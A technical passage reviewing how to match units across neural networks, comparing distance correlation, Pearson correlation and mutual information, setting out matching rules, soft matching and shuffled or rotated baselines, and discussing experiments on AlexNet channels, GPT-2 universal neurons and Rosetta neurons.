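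Two units could have such a relation if one responds only to a narrow range of the other's values. Suppose A's unit takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B's unit fires only when A's value falls within a window that covers 15% of that range.

| Position of the window | Pearson | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of the range | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| In the middle | 0 | 0.32 |

Distance correlation offers almost no advantage over Pearson correlation when the window is at the edge of the range. It detects a moderate relation when the window is in the middle, where Pearson correlation detects none. If the window is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the average absolute Pearson correlation is 0.31, so a linear score detects many of these relations.

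Pospelov and colleagues tested a similar situation in simulations where they knew which neurons depended on which variables. Each simulation had 20 behavioural variables and 500 artificial neurons, and each neuron depended on exactly one variable, so 5% of the 10,000 possible pairs were truly related. In the main test, the variables changed continuously over 40 minutes, and each neuron responded while its variable was within a randomly placed window containing 15% of that variable's values.

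The neuron fired an average of 0.1 times per second outside the window, and its rate was 2 to 64 times higher inside it, depending on the condition. The team also varied how often the neuron skipped a response, from never to 80% of the time. They turned the firing into a slow, noisy signal like the one calcium imaging records in a living brain. They ran five simulations of each of the 54 conditions.

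INTENSE and Pearson correlation were tested with the same procedure, including the same kind of time-shifted baseline and search for delays. INTENSE had the higher $F_1$ score, which balances missed pairs against false ones, in 47 of the 54 conditions. When signals were strong and neurons never skipped a response, it found more than twice as many true pairs as correlation did, and 99% of the pairs it reported were real. In a second test, which used on/off variables, INTENSE did no better than a comparison of mean activity. This is consistent with the on/off identity, because a relation between two-state variables cannot be curved.

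The choice of significance test mattered even more than the choice of measure. Tests that treated every moment as an independent observation found most of the true pairs, but only 6 to 13% of their detections were real, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Some of the gain comes from the variables INTENSE uses, not from mutual information itself. Its estimator misses non-monotone relations between single variables, so INTENSE gives it both a variable $x$ and its squared distance from a centre, $(x-c)^2$. A response in the middle of the range then has a monotone relation with the second term. In recordings from 16 mice, Pearson correlation with the original variables detected 54% of the relations that INTENSE found, while a linear prediction from the expanded variables detected 75%. For the direction the mouse faced, where a linear scale makes little sense because 359 degrees is next to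 0, Pearson correlation detected only 30%.

This benchmark matches neurons with behaviour, not with units in another network. Its artificial neurons were all given a narrow window, which favours measures that can detect one. The benchmark shows that a linear score can miss many true pairs when their relations are non-monotone, but it does not estimate how common such relations are between the units of two networks.

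Distance correlation also detects some non-monotone relations that are poor grounds for matching two units. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw find a positive distance correlation between two variables with a bivariate t-distribution, where one variable's average is the same whatever the other's value, and only its spread changes. Two units have a similar relation if they are silent on the same half of the inputs and vary independently around zero on the rest. Their Pearson and Spearman correlations are 0, and their distance correlation is 0.33. The units are dependent, but only because they are silent on the same inputs.

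### Why dependence is too weak a criterion

*Brownian distance covariance* (2010) presents distance covariance as a powerful way to test for all types of dependence. This power is a problem in unit matching because almost every pair of units is dependent in some way.

A bright photograph may raise the activations of hundreds of units in both networks, including units that detect different things. If two units respond linearly to brightness, which accounts for 2% of each unit's variance, and are otherwise independent, their Pearson correlation is 0.02. For normally distributed units, the chi-square shortcut for testing distance correlation reaches significance at a Pearson correlation of about 0.019 with 10,000 photographs and about 0.006 with 100,000. Contrast, image sharpness and indoor lighting could have similar effects, as could language or document type in text.

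The number of pairs also makes testing difficult. With 512 units in each layer, 262,144 tests at the 5% level would produce about 13,000 false positives even if no units were related. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would require a p-value below $2\times10^{-7}$. A permutation test would need more than five million shuffles per pair to produce a p-value that small.

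Dependence is a yes-or-no property, so Böttcher considers its "strength" not well defined in general. He argues that when each variable is a list of several numbers, only p-values always allow a meaningful comparison. For matching, p-values are close to useless because nearly all pairs of units are dependent. Distance correlation, Spearman correlation and mutual information define strength differently, and the noisy pair shows how far they can disagree. Anyone matching units has to decide which kind of strength counts as sameness. For a sparse feature detector, agreement on the inputs that activate it most is a sensible choice, but that choice doesn't follow from any theorem about independence.

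### Features that occur together

The false matches that are hardest to rule out have high scores. Suppose that 5% of photographs show a cat. The ears are visible in 90% of those and the tail in 60%, independently of each other. A's unit detects cat ears and a unit in B detects cat tails, both without error. They fire together on 2.7% of the photographs, and their correlation is 0.73. Since the units are on/off, their distance correlation is also 0.73.

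Suppose B also has an ear detector that fires on only half of the visible ears and never on anything else. Its score with A's unit is 0.70, so the search still picks the tail detector, which scores higher. Every measure in the correlation family leads to this choice, because all of them give the same two scores. Mutual information can't show which unit detects ears either, because it depends only on how often the units fire together.

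Behavioural data have the same difficulty. A mouse that is running also has a high speed, so a neuron tuned to one will seem tuned to the other. Pospelov and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. In their recordings, 1,480 neurons (counted once per session) at first appeared to respond to two or more variables. After they accounted for related variables, 868 remained, a drop of 41%.

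Most of that drop came from rules that the researchers had fixed in advance, such as crediting running before speed, and from a check on where in the arena a neuron was most active. A purely statistical check changed much less. It tested 260 pairs of related variables that the rules had not settled, to see whether each variable still carried information about the neuron once the other was known. In 92.7% of the pairs, both did. The rules required knowing what the variables meant, and that knowledge is not available when matching unlabelled units.

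If you do know the common cause, you can control for it. Partial distance correlation does this with the U-centred tables from the bias-corrected estimate. Let $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ be the tables of the two units and $\tilde C$ that of the third variable. As Zhen and colleagues set it out, one first removes from each unit's table the part that is proportional to $\tilde C$:

$$\tilde A - \frac{\tilde A\cdot\tilde C}{\tilde C\cdot\tilde C}\,\tilde C, \qquad \tilde B - \frac{\tilde B\cdot\tilde C}{\tilde C\cdot\tilde C}\,\tilde C$$

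Here the dot stands for the average product of entries in the bias-corrected formula. The squared partial distance correlation is the dot product of the two remainders, divided by the square root of each remainder's dot product with itself. In terms of the squared distance correlations between the three variables, the numerator is proportional to

$$\mathcal R^2_{XY} - \mathcal R^2_{XZ}\,\mathcal R^2_{YZ}$$

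In the cat example, let $Z$ record whether the photograph shows a cat. The ear detector has a correlation of 0.946 with $Z$, and the tail detector has a correlation of 0.767 with $Z$. Their product, 0.73, equals the correlation between the detectors, so the numerator is 0. Partial distance correlation is therefore 0, as it should be, because the detectors are related only through cats. Ordinary partial correlation, the linear version, is also 0.

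Partial distance correlation can be 0 even when two units are related after holding a third variable fixed, because squaring removes the signs of the correlations. Suppose two units and a third variable are each on half the time and off otherwise. Each unit has a correlation of 0.4 with the third variable, and the units have a correlation of −0.16 with each other. The partial distance correlation is 0 because (−0.16)² equals 0.4² × 0.4², but the ordinary partial correlation is −0.38.

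Both methods need a record of the common cause for every input. Pospelov and colleagues note that they can control only for what they measured. Someone comparing two image networks would need labels for cats, dogs, kitchens and everything else that makes features appear together. Changing the inputs may be easier. Pictures of cats cropped to the head would separate ears from tails, just as fur coats separate fur from dogs. The inputs on which two matched units disagree are also worth checking. In the cat example, 40% of the photographs that activate the ear detector don't activate the tail detector, and the tail is out of view in all of those.

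### When one unit corresponds to several

Every measure so far compares one unit with one other unit. If network B splits a feature among several units, those units may all score poorly.

Suppose network A has one unit that fires for dogs, in 10% of photographs. Network B has ten units, each for a different breed. Each fires in 1% of photographs, and no two fire together. Every breed unit has a correlation and a distance correlation of 0.30 with the dog unit. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the dog unit without a match, even though adding up the ten breed units reproduces it exactly.

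Correlation also falls when a unit blends several signals. If a unit in A is the sum of $k$ independent units in B with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two units, 0.50 for four and 0.25 for sixteen.

In the most extreme case, the individual scores are exactly zero. Suppose two units in B each fire on half the inputs, independently of each other, and a unit in A fires when exactly one of them does. B's two units together determine whether A's unit fires, but knowing only one of them tells you nothing about it, so no pairwise measure can detect the relation, including mutual information and distance correlation.

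Real features are probably rarely this awkward, but a milder version caused trouble in a second simulation by Pospelov and colleagues. They gave some artificial neurons a single preferred variable, let others respond to a weighted sum of two, and let a third group respond only to two variables in combination. INTENSE, which tests one variable at a time, had these $F_1$ scores:

| What the neuron responds to | $F_1$ of INTENSE |
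|---|---|
| One variable | 0.66 to 1.00 |
| A weighted sum of two | 0.59 to 0.83 |
| Two in combination | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Generalised linear models, which predict a neuron's activity from all the variables together, did even worse on combinations. The best of them scored 0.05 and 0.06, and adding explicit interaction terms didn't help. So testing variables jointly can still fail when the signal is weak.

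Distance correlation can compare a unit with a group of units, because it uses only distances between inputs, and these can be computed from several activations at once. The dog unit has a distance correlation of 0.92 with the ten breed units as a group. In the example where A's unit fires only when exactly one of two other units does, its distance correlation with the pair is 0.53, whereas linear regression on the two units explains none of its variance. Regression works better for the dog unit, because it recovers that unit perfectly and shows which breed units contribute.

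Comparing groups of units involves many more candidates and requires stricter baselines. A layer of 512 units contains 130,816 pairs, so scoring every pair against each of 512 units in the other network takes 67 million comparisons. Regression on the whole layer avoids this search but can fit noise. With 512 unrelated predictors, it explains 51% of a unit's variance by chance on 1,000 inputs and 5% on 10,000. Testing the regression on inputs not used to fit it removes the benefit of this chance fit.

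## Turning scores into matches

Scoring every unit in network A against every unit in network B gives a matrix with one row for each unit in A and one column for each unit in B. A researcher then needs a rule for choosing pairs from it. They also need to know how high the chosen scores would be by chance, because the best of thousands of candidates can score well even when none is a real match.

### Rules for choosing pairs

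Suppose each network has three units, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Semi-matching takes the highest score in each row. This matches A1 and A2 to B1, matches A3 to B2, and leaves B3 unmatched. The result depends on the direction of the search. Searching from B to A instead matches both B1 and B2 to A1.

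One-to-one matching, known as the assignment problem, uses every unit exactly once and maximises the total score. Of the six possible pairings here, the best is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.9. Larger layers have too many pairings to try them all, but exact methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. (Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this step, but it maximises the number of pairs and ignores their scores.) The total is never higher than with semi-matching, which maximises the same sum with fewer restrictions.

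One-to-one matching splits up A1 and B1, the best pair in the matrix, because pairing A2 with B1 raises A2's score by more than pairing A1 with B2 lowers A1's. It also has to pair A3 with B3, whose score is 0.3. Li and colleagues describe how this could happen in real networks if one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, which leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner. A low score under this rule can therefore mean that a unit's natural counterpart was matched to another unit. Semi-matching is better for checking whether a particular unit has a counterpart, and one-to-one matching is better for measuring how well two whole layers correspond.

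Mutual nearest neighbours are pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. Only A1–B1 qualifies here. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use this rule to find what they call Rosetta neurons, which respond alike in independently trained models. They also try a looser rule, which finds more pairs because each unit only has to be among the other's top $k$ matches.

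The mutual rule has no minimum score, so it can accept pairs of unrelated units. If the scores in an $N\times N$ matrix were independent random numbers, each entry would be the highest in both its row and its column with probability $1/(2N-1)$. About $N/2$ pairs would then qualify, or 256 for two layers of 512 units.

Another approach is to set a threshold first. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, keep all pairs of sparse autoencoder latents that score at least 0.7, then find the largest set of pairs in which no latent appears twice. In the example, three pairs pass the threshold: A1–B1, A1–B2 and A2–B1. Choosing A1–B1 would block the other two, so the largest set is A1–B2 and A2–B1. This is maximum-cardinality matching, the problem that Hopcroft–Karp solves. It ignores how far scores exceed the threshold, so it may select two pairs at 0.71 over one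 at 0.99.

Peng and colleagues also use a stricter "exclusive" version, which keeps a pair only if neither member has another partner above the threshold. This version keeps no pairs in the example.

| Rule | Pairs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching, A chooses | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 | 0.70 |
| Semi-matching, B chooses | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3 | 0.67 |
| One-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.63 |
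| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1 | 0.90 |
| Largest matching at 0.7 or above | A1–B2, A2–B1 | 0.80 |
| Exclusive matching at 0.7 or above | none | – |

The same matrix gives anything from zero to three matches, so a count of matched units means little unless the rule comes with it.

### Soft matching for layers of different sizes

One-to-one matching doesn't apply directly when the layers have different numbers of units. Semi-matching still works, but it favours wide layers. Khosla and Williams (2023) show this in *Soft Matching Distance* with three small networks. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z's six units are copies of all the units in X and Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect score of 1 to X and Z, and also to Y and Z, although X and Y score 0 with each other. Allowing each unit of Z only one partner doesn't help, because each of X's three units can still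 be matched to its own copy in Z.

Their solution comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each unit in A holds an equal share of one unit of goods, $1/N_A$, and each unit in B must receive $1/N_B$. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is their correlation, the soft matching score is

$$s = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,r_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_A},\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_B},\quad P_{ij}\ge 0$$

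In the example, each unit of X holds 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other 1/6 has to go to a unit copied from Y, with which its correlation is 0. The score is therefore 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5, in either order of the two networks.

When the layers are the same size, splitting units' shares never gives a higher score than the best one-to-one matching, so $s$ is the mean correlation of that matching (0.63 for the 3-by-3 matrix). If we scale each activation vector to mean 0 and length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is $2-2r$, so the same matching also minimises the average squared distance, which is $2-2s$. The square root of this minimum is the soft matching distance. It obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

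Other scores can replace correlation in the formula. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025), which extends the method to match layers and units together, allows any suitable measure of dissimilarity. Squared distance correlation fits especially well because it is the cosine of the angle between two centred distance tables, so the square root of $2-2s$ is again a true distance.

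Papers compute soft matching scores in different ways. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the transport plan to blend one network's units, then correlates each blend with a unit of the other network. If a unit in B is the sum of two uncorrelated units in A with equal variance, its correlation is 0.71 with each of them but 1 with an equal blend of the two.

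Soft matching still has to match every unit, including units with no counterpart. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) relaxes this requirement by letting some units stay unmatched. If we matched only two-thirds of the units in the 3-by-3 example, A3 and B3 would be left unmatched and the mean score would rise to 0.80. The user has to decide how much to leave unmatched.

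Finding the plan takes time roughly proportional to $n^3\log n$ for $n$ units per layer. This is practical for 512 units, but it would take about 13 million times as long for 98,304 units, the number of neurons in GPT-2 medium.

### Why the best score is too high

The Pearson correlation of two unrelated units over $n$ independent inputs is close to normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. Most such correlations are tiny, but a search reports the largest of $m$ of them, which is roughly

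$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

With 98,304 candidates and 1,000 inputs, the largest chance correlation is about 0.15, so a unit with no counterpart would still appear to have a partner at that level. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that for a fixed sample size, the largest chance correlation can get close to 1 as the number of candidates grows. It grows very slowly, though. Searching 512 candidates instead of 98,304 lowers it only from 0.15 to 0.11, whereas using 100 times as many inputs divides it by ten.

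This formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not independent. If a unit's activations change so slowly that 1,000 tokens are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the largest chance correlation rises above 0.4. Matching a unit to a combination of several units inflates the score further because there are many more combinations than units. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of the best chance correlation for that case.

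One way to keep the search for a partner from inflating its score is to choose the partner on half of the inputs and compute the score on the other half, provided the halves contain different documents. A unit without a counterpart then scores about 0.

### Shuffled and rotated baselines

To get a baseline, the researcher repeats the whole search, with the same number of candidates, on data that has no true counterparts. The simplest way to create such data is to shuffle one network's inputs, as in a permutation test.

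All of B's units should get the same shuffle. Shuffling each one separately would make B's near-duplicates independent of each other, so a high score would be more likely to arise by chance than in the real search. The baseline should also repeat every choice made in the real analysis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compares whole layers, applies one shuffle to all the layers of a model, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and takes the maximum again. Such corrections can change a conclusion. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the reported overall similarity between models came from the width of their layers and from picking the best pair of layers.

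When Dravid and colleagues shuffled token positions, only about 20 to 100 pairs of mutual nearest neighbours remained, in models with at least tens of thousands of neurons. Independent random scores would have left about half of the neurons in pairs. The shuffle probably left far fewer because neurons within a network are correlated, so the same few partners score highest for many neurons. Running the shuffle is therefore a safer way to estimate how many pairs arise by chance than relying on a formula.

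A shuffled baseline is easy to exceed when there is a lot of data. Even if Gurnee and colleagues had counted each of their roughly 195,000 contexts as a single input, the largest chance correlation among 98,304 neurons would have been about 0.01. Two neurons that merely respond to the same kind of document would easily have a higher correlation than that.

The team used a stricter baseline that keeps the inputs aligned but changes the units. For each layer of the second model, they multiplied the neurons' activations by a matrix of random normal numbers, which is approximately a rotation. Each resulting unit is a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Together, the mixtures carry essentially the same information as the original neurons, so a neuron in the first model beats this baseline only if the second model's neurons match it better than the random mixtures do.

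Suppose A's neuron has an exact copy in B, in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Its highest correlation with any neuron in that layer is 1, but its highest correlation with a random mixture of those neurons is only about 0.06, because the copy is a small part of each mixture. If B instead represented the same feature along a random direction in the layer, rather than in a single neuron, the best neuron and the best mixture would both score about 0.06.

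Gurnee and colleagues subtract the baseline to get a neuron's excess correlation:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\big(c_m - b_m\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of other models, $c_m$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, and the baseline $b_m$ is its highest correlation with any random mixture of that model's neurons. They call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, but note that no principled threshold exists. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.65 and its baselines average 0.20, its excess is 0.45, so it fails this test even though it would pass a 0.5 threshold on raw correlation.

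Rarely active neurons can exceed the rotated baseline more easily. A mixture of thousands of neurons is roughly normally distributed, and a neuron that is on for 1% of tokens and off otherwise can't have a correlation above 0.27 with any normal variable. Its baseline is therefore low partly because of the shape of its distribution. The raw correlations are worth reporting next to the excess over the baseline.

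Khosla and Williams vary the amount of rotation. They draw a random rotation $Q$ and apply $Q^\alpha$ to one network's activations, where $\alpha=0$ leaves the units unchanged and $\alpha=1$ applies the full rotation. If the soft matching score falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, the two networks' units line up better than arbitrary axes would. A rotation preserves all distances between inputs, so the fall can't come from a change in the layer's overall geometry.

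| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | each unit's distribution, number of candidates | every relation between the networks |
| Random rotation | inputs, information in the layer | the network's own choice of units |
| Untrained networks | inputs, architecture | everything learned in training |

Dravid and colleagues also used untrained networks, which yielded very few matches. For sparse autoencoders, Peng and colleagues compared latents with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. If two datasets were so alike that any method would find the same directions in both, the principal components would match too.

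### Baselines for scores that are never negative

A Pearson baseline can't be used as a distance correlation baseline. The Pearson correlation of a single pair of unrelated units averages 0, because positive and negative values are equally likely. But the plain distance correlation of two unrelated, normally distributed units averages about 0.06 on 1,000 inputs, even before any search for the best match.

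The inflation also differs between candidates. The average squared score for two unrelated on/off units is about a third of that for two unrelated normally distributed units. A candidate can therefore rank higher because of the shape of its distribution. The corrected estimate removes this bias from the average score of a pair, but the best of 98,304 corrected scores is still well above 0.

Each unit therefore needs its own baseline, computed with the same estimator, inputs, candidates and treatment of signs as the real search. This also applies to mutual information, whose binned estimates can be inflated far more, and to absolute correlations. Ignoring the sign of Pearson correlations doubles the number of chances for a high score, but this only raises the figure for 1,000 inputs from 0.152 to 0.156.

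### The cost of all pairs

A single matrix product can give the squared distance correlation for every pair of units, just as it can give every Pearson correlation. This requires computing each unit's centred distance table once, scaling it, and flattening it into a vector.

Storing the tables is harder than doing the arithmetic. With 1,000 inputs, each unit's table has a million entries, so the tables for 98,304 units take about 393 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, or half that if the program uses their symmetry. Comparing two such networks takes about $2\times10^{16}$ operations, or a little over three minutes on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ per second. The program can therefore work in blocks and rebuild tables when it needs them again. A block of a thousand units from each network takes only 8 gigabytes. Each shuffle for a baseline requires another matrix product.

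The fast algorithms for single pairs are a poor choice here. Chaudhuri and Hu scored one pair on 1,024 inputs in about a millisecond on their desktop computer, and at that rate 9.7 billion pairs would take 112 days. Their method is better suited to scoring a few candidates on many inputs. They suggest it for feature screening, which ranks candidate variables by their distance correlation with a target. Ranking the possible partners of one unit is a similar task.

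With 10,000 inputs, the search would take over five hours and the tables would need $10^{13}$ numbers. It is more practical to search on a small sample and rescore the leading candidates on a larger one. Keeping 50 candidates for each of 98,304 units leaves 4.9 million pairs. At the speed Chaudhuri and Hu report for 16,384 inputs, rescoring these pairs would take about 27 hours. Using new inputs for the second stage also removes the inflation introduced by the first stage.

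A shortlist made with Pearson correlation is faster to compute but can miss curved matches. A unit's square can have a Pearson correlation of 0 with it, in which case the square is no more likely to make the shortlist than an unrelated unit. The slower measure would then rescore mostly linear matches, and finding few curved ones would not show that few exist. Making the shortlist with distance correlation on a subsample avoids this problem. Another solution is to add a second column for each unit, holding the squared distance of its activation from its mean, and run Pearson on both columns. This finds symmetrical curves like the parabola but can miss others. With any shortlist, it makes sense to run the full search for a few hundred random units and count how often the shortlist missed the best match.

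### Choosing the inputs

Matching units that rarely fire requires a large sample. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 will probably not fire in a sample of 1,000 tokens, which leaves its correlation undefined. It would fire about 100 times in the 10 million tokens that Dravid and colleagues used for each pair of language models.

Rare firing also makes chance matches stronger. Suppose a latent fires on 10 of 1,000 inputs, and 98,304 unrelated latents each also fire on 10. The best match among them will typically fire on three of the same inputs as the first latent. That gives a correlation of 0.29, about twice what the formula for normal units predicts. With 100 firings in 10,000 inputs, the best chance score falls to between 0.06 and 0.07. The number of firing examples is therefore a better guide to reliability than the total number of inputs.

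Picking inputs on which A's unit fires gives more examples of it firing, but distorts the score. In the earlier example, A's unit fires on 1% of tokens and B's broader unit fires on 5%, including all of those, with a correlation of 0.44. On a sample of 500 tokens that activate A's unit and 500 random ones, the correlation rises to 0.96, because the sample contains few of the tokens on which only B's unit fires. Giving each token a weight that restores its natural frequency corrects this on average. Adding tokens on which B's unit fires also helps, since those are where the two units disagree.

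Dravid and colleagues matched an image generator with a model that analyses images. They generated 50,000 pictures, balanced across the ImageNet classes, and fed them to the second model. Balancing gives rare classes enough examples, but the scores are then based on generated pictures with artificial class frequencies.

Sometimes the inputs need aligning. Image models can divide a picture into different grids, so Dravid and colleagues resample the activations onto a common grid. Language models can split the same text into different tokens. One model might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while another splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness". Dravid and colleagues keep only the boundaries that both models share, which here leaves "un" and "happiness", and average each unit's activations within each piece. If a unit in the second model outputs 0 on "happi" and 4 on "ness", it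 gets a value of 2 for "happiness".

The averaging weakens sharp responses to single tokens, and how much it weakens them depends on how the other model splits the text. A detector of word endings could therefore score lower against a model with a different tokeniser even if that model has an equivalent detector. One can measure this effect by matching two models that share a tokeniser, first on the original tokens and then after averaging over the coarser pieces.

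## Experiments that match neurons across networks

Almost all experiments that match neurons across networks have scored pairs with Pearson correlation. They consistently find that some neurons have close counterparts in independently trained networks but most do not. It is less clear how many of the unmatched neurons really lack a counterpart and how many have one that Pearson correlation misses.

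### Image classifiers

Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers based on AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They recorded each channel's activations over the ImageNet validation set, counting every position in every image as a separate input, and compared channels only within the same layer. In the first layer, a channel's best correlation with any channel of another network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, and deeper layers matched less well.

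| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

For most first-layer channels, semi-matching and one-to-one matching chose the same partner, so the best matches don't depend on which rule is used. The team didn't use a rotated baseline, so the lower scores are hard to interpret. First-layer channels mostly respond to edges and patches of colour. Two channels that detect different edges can still correlate moderately, so a channel whose best score is 0.3 probably has no counterpart.

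Li and colleagues also predicted each channel from several channels of the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, predictions used an average of 4.7 channels and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 when the mapping could use every channel without a penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 channels did nearly as well as all of them (0.392 compared with 0.372). They conclude that these layers spread some features over a few units each.

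That reading is more convincing for the first layer than for the second. With the strongest penalties, errors were about 0.5, which is probably the error of a mapping that predicts nothing. If so, the full mapping explained about two-thirds of the variance in the first layer but only about a quarter in the second. Errors were higher still in layers three to five, and the team did not fully understand why.

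### The check with mutual information

Because correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information. They drew 60,000 activations at random and sorted each channel's values into bins holding 5% each, plus a separate bin for values at or near zero. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. They concluded that correlation was adequate and that mutual information would not change their findings qualitatively.

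The estimate looks sound, because with 21 bins per channel and 60,000 samples, two unrelated channels would score only about 0.005 bits on average. But the eight best pairs are the least likely to change with the choice of measure. Their correlations are close to 1, which means their activations lie almost on a straight line. Any reasonable measure will rank such pairs near the top.

So the check supports only the narrow claim that the best linear matches are not artefacts of a linear score. A nonlinear measure could make more difference for the 17% of first-layer channels and 92% of fourth-layer channels that have no linear match above 0.5. For the poor matches, the paper shows pictures of the eight worst pairs in each of the first two layers and describes the results as qualitatively the same. It doesn't count how many channels changed partner or how many gained a good match. All four networks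 also had the same architecture, which predates the transformers in the later experiments.

### A few percent of GPT-2's neurons

Gurnee and colleagues chose the conditions most favourable to finding matches, comparing five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation exceeded the rotated baseline by more than 0.5, on average, across the other four models. They repeated this with a second size of GPT-2 and with Pythia-160M, a small model from another family.

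| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(The paper prints 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, which doesn't fit its own count.)

A neuron with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all four. For universal neurons, the best correlation in the most similar model averaged only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths, so the team suggests comparing only adjacent layers in larger models, where scoring every pair takes too much computation.

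The team wrote several hundred automatic tests to find out what the universal neurons respond to. Each test labelled every token, for example by whether it contained a digit, and measured how much of a neuron's variance the label explained. The most common type of universal neuron fires on one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous position, to the position in the text, to negation or plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

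Universal neurons are also active less often than other neurons in the same layer. They have a large negative bias, so the input to their activation function is usually negative but occasionally very high. Gurnee and colleagues expected this of neurons that each detect a single feature.

However, the score may explain part of the pattern. Pearson correlation favours rare, large activations, and rarely active neurons tend to have low rotated baselines. A neuron that is active more often could have an equally good counterpart and still miss the 0.5 threshold because its baseline is higher.

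### When universal neurons appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* follows five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. It computes the same kind of excess correlation for each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four, so its percentages are hard to compare directly with the 4.16% above. The table shows the percentage of universal neurons at three points in training.

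| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The paper concludes that universal neurons emerge early and increase steadily. The increase is small, and most of it comes before 200,000 steps. The first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, and by then the share of universal neurons at the 0.5 threshold is 83% of its value at 300,000 steps. Most universal neurons must therefore have formed before the first checkpoint, and earlier checkpoints would be needed to find out when.

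More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle. This measure shows whether a neuron still has a close counterpart, but not whether the counterpart is the same neuron as before.

### Rosetta neurons and model size

The term "Rosetta neuron" comes from a 2023 paper in which Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher identified neurons shared by a range of vision models. Dravid and colleagues now use it for neurons that are mutual nearest neighbours under Pearson correlation, and in a 2026 study they examined how the number of such neurons changes as models grow. They studied language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with between roughly 100 million and 30 billion parameters. For vision, they matched image generators with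 models that analyse images, up to about 5 billion parameters.

In each comparison they paired models of similar size from different families, then repeated the match at larger sizes. The number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to $x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the matched models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by about 60%. The curves fit closely ($R^2$ around 0.99), but each has only three to six points, so the exponents are less certain than the downward trend in the share. The trend also held when they counted neurons that matched across three families, and when they accepted each neuron's top $k$ matches instead of only the best one.

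Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly the best single neuron isolates that feature from the others. They then assume that training settles on the values that maximise

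$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps a lot, while cleaning up an already clean one helps little. At the maximum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. This gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

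for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. Putting this back into the limit on the total shows that $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of features clean enough to match across networks grows at the same rate. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between 2 and 1.4.

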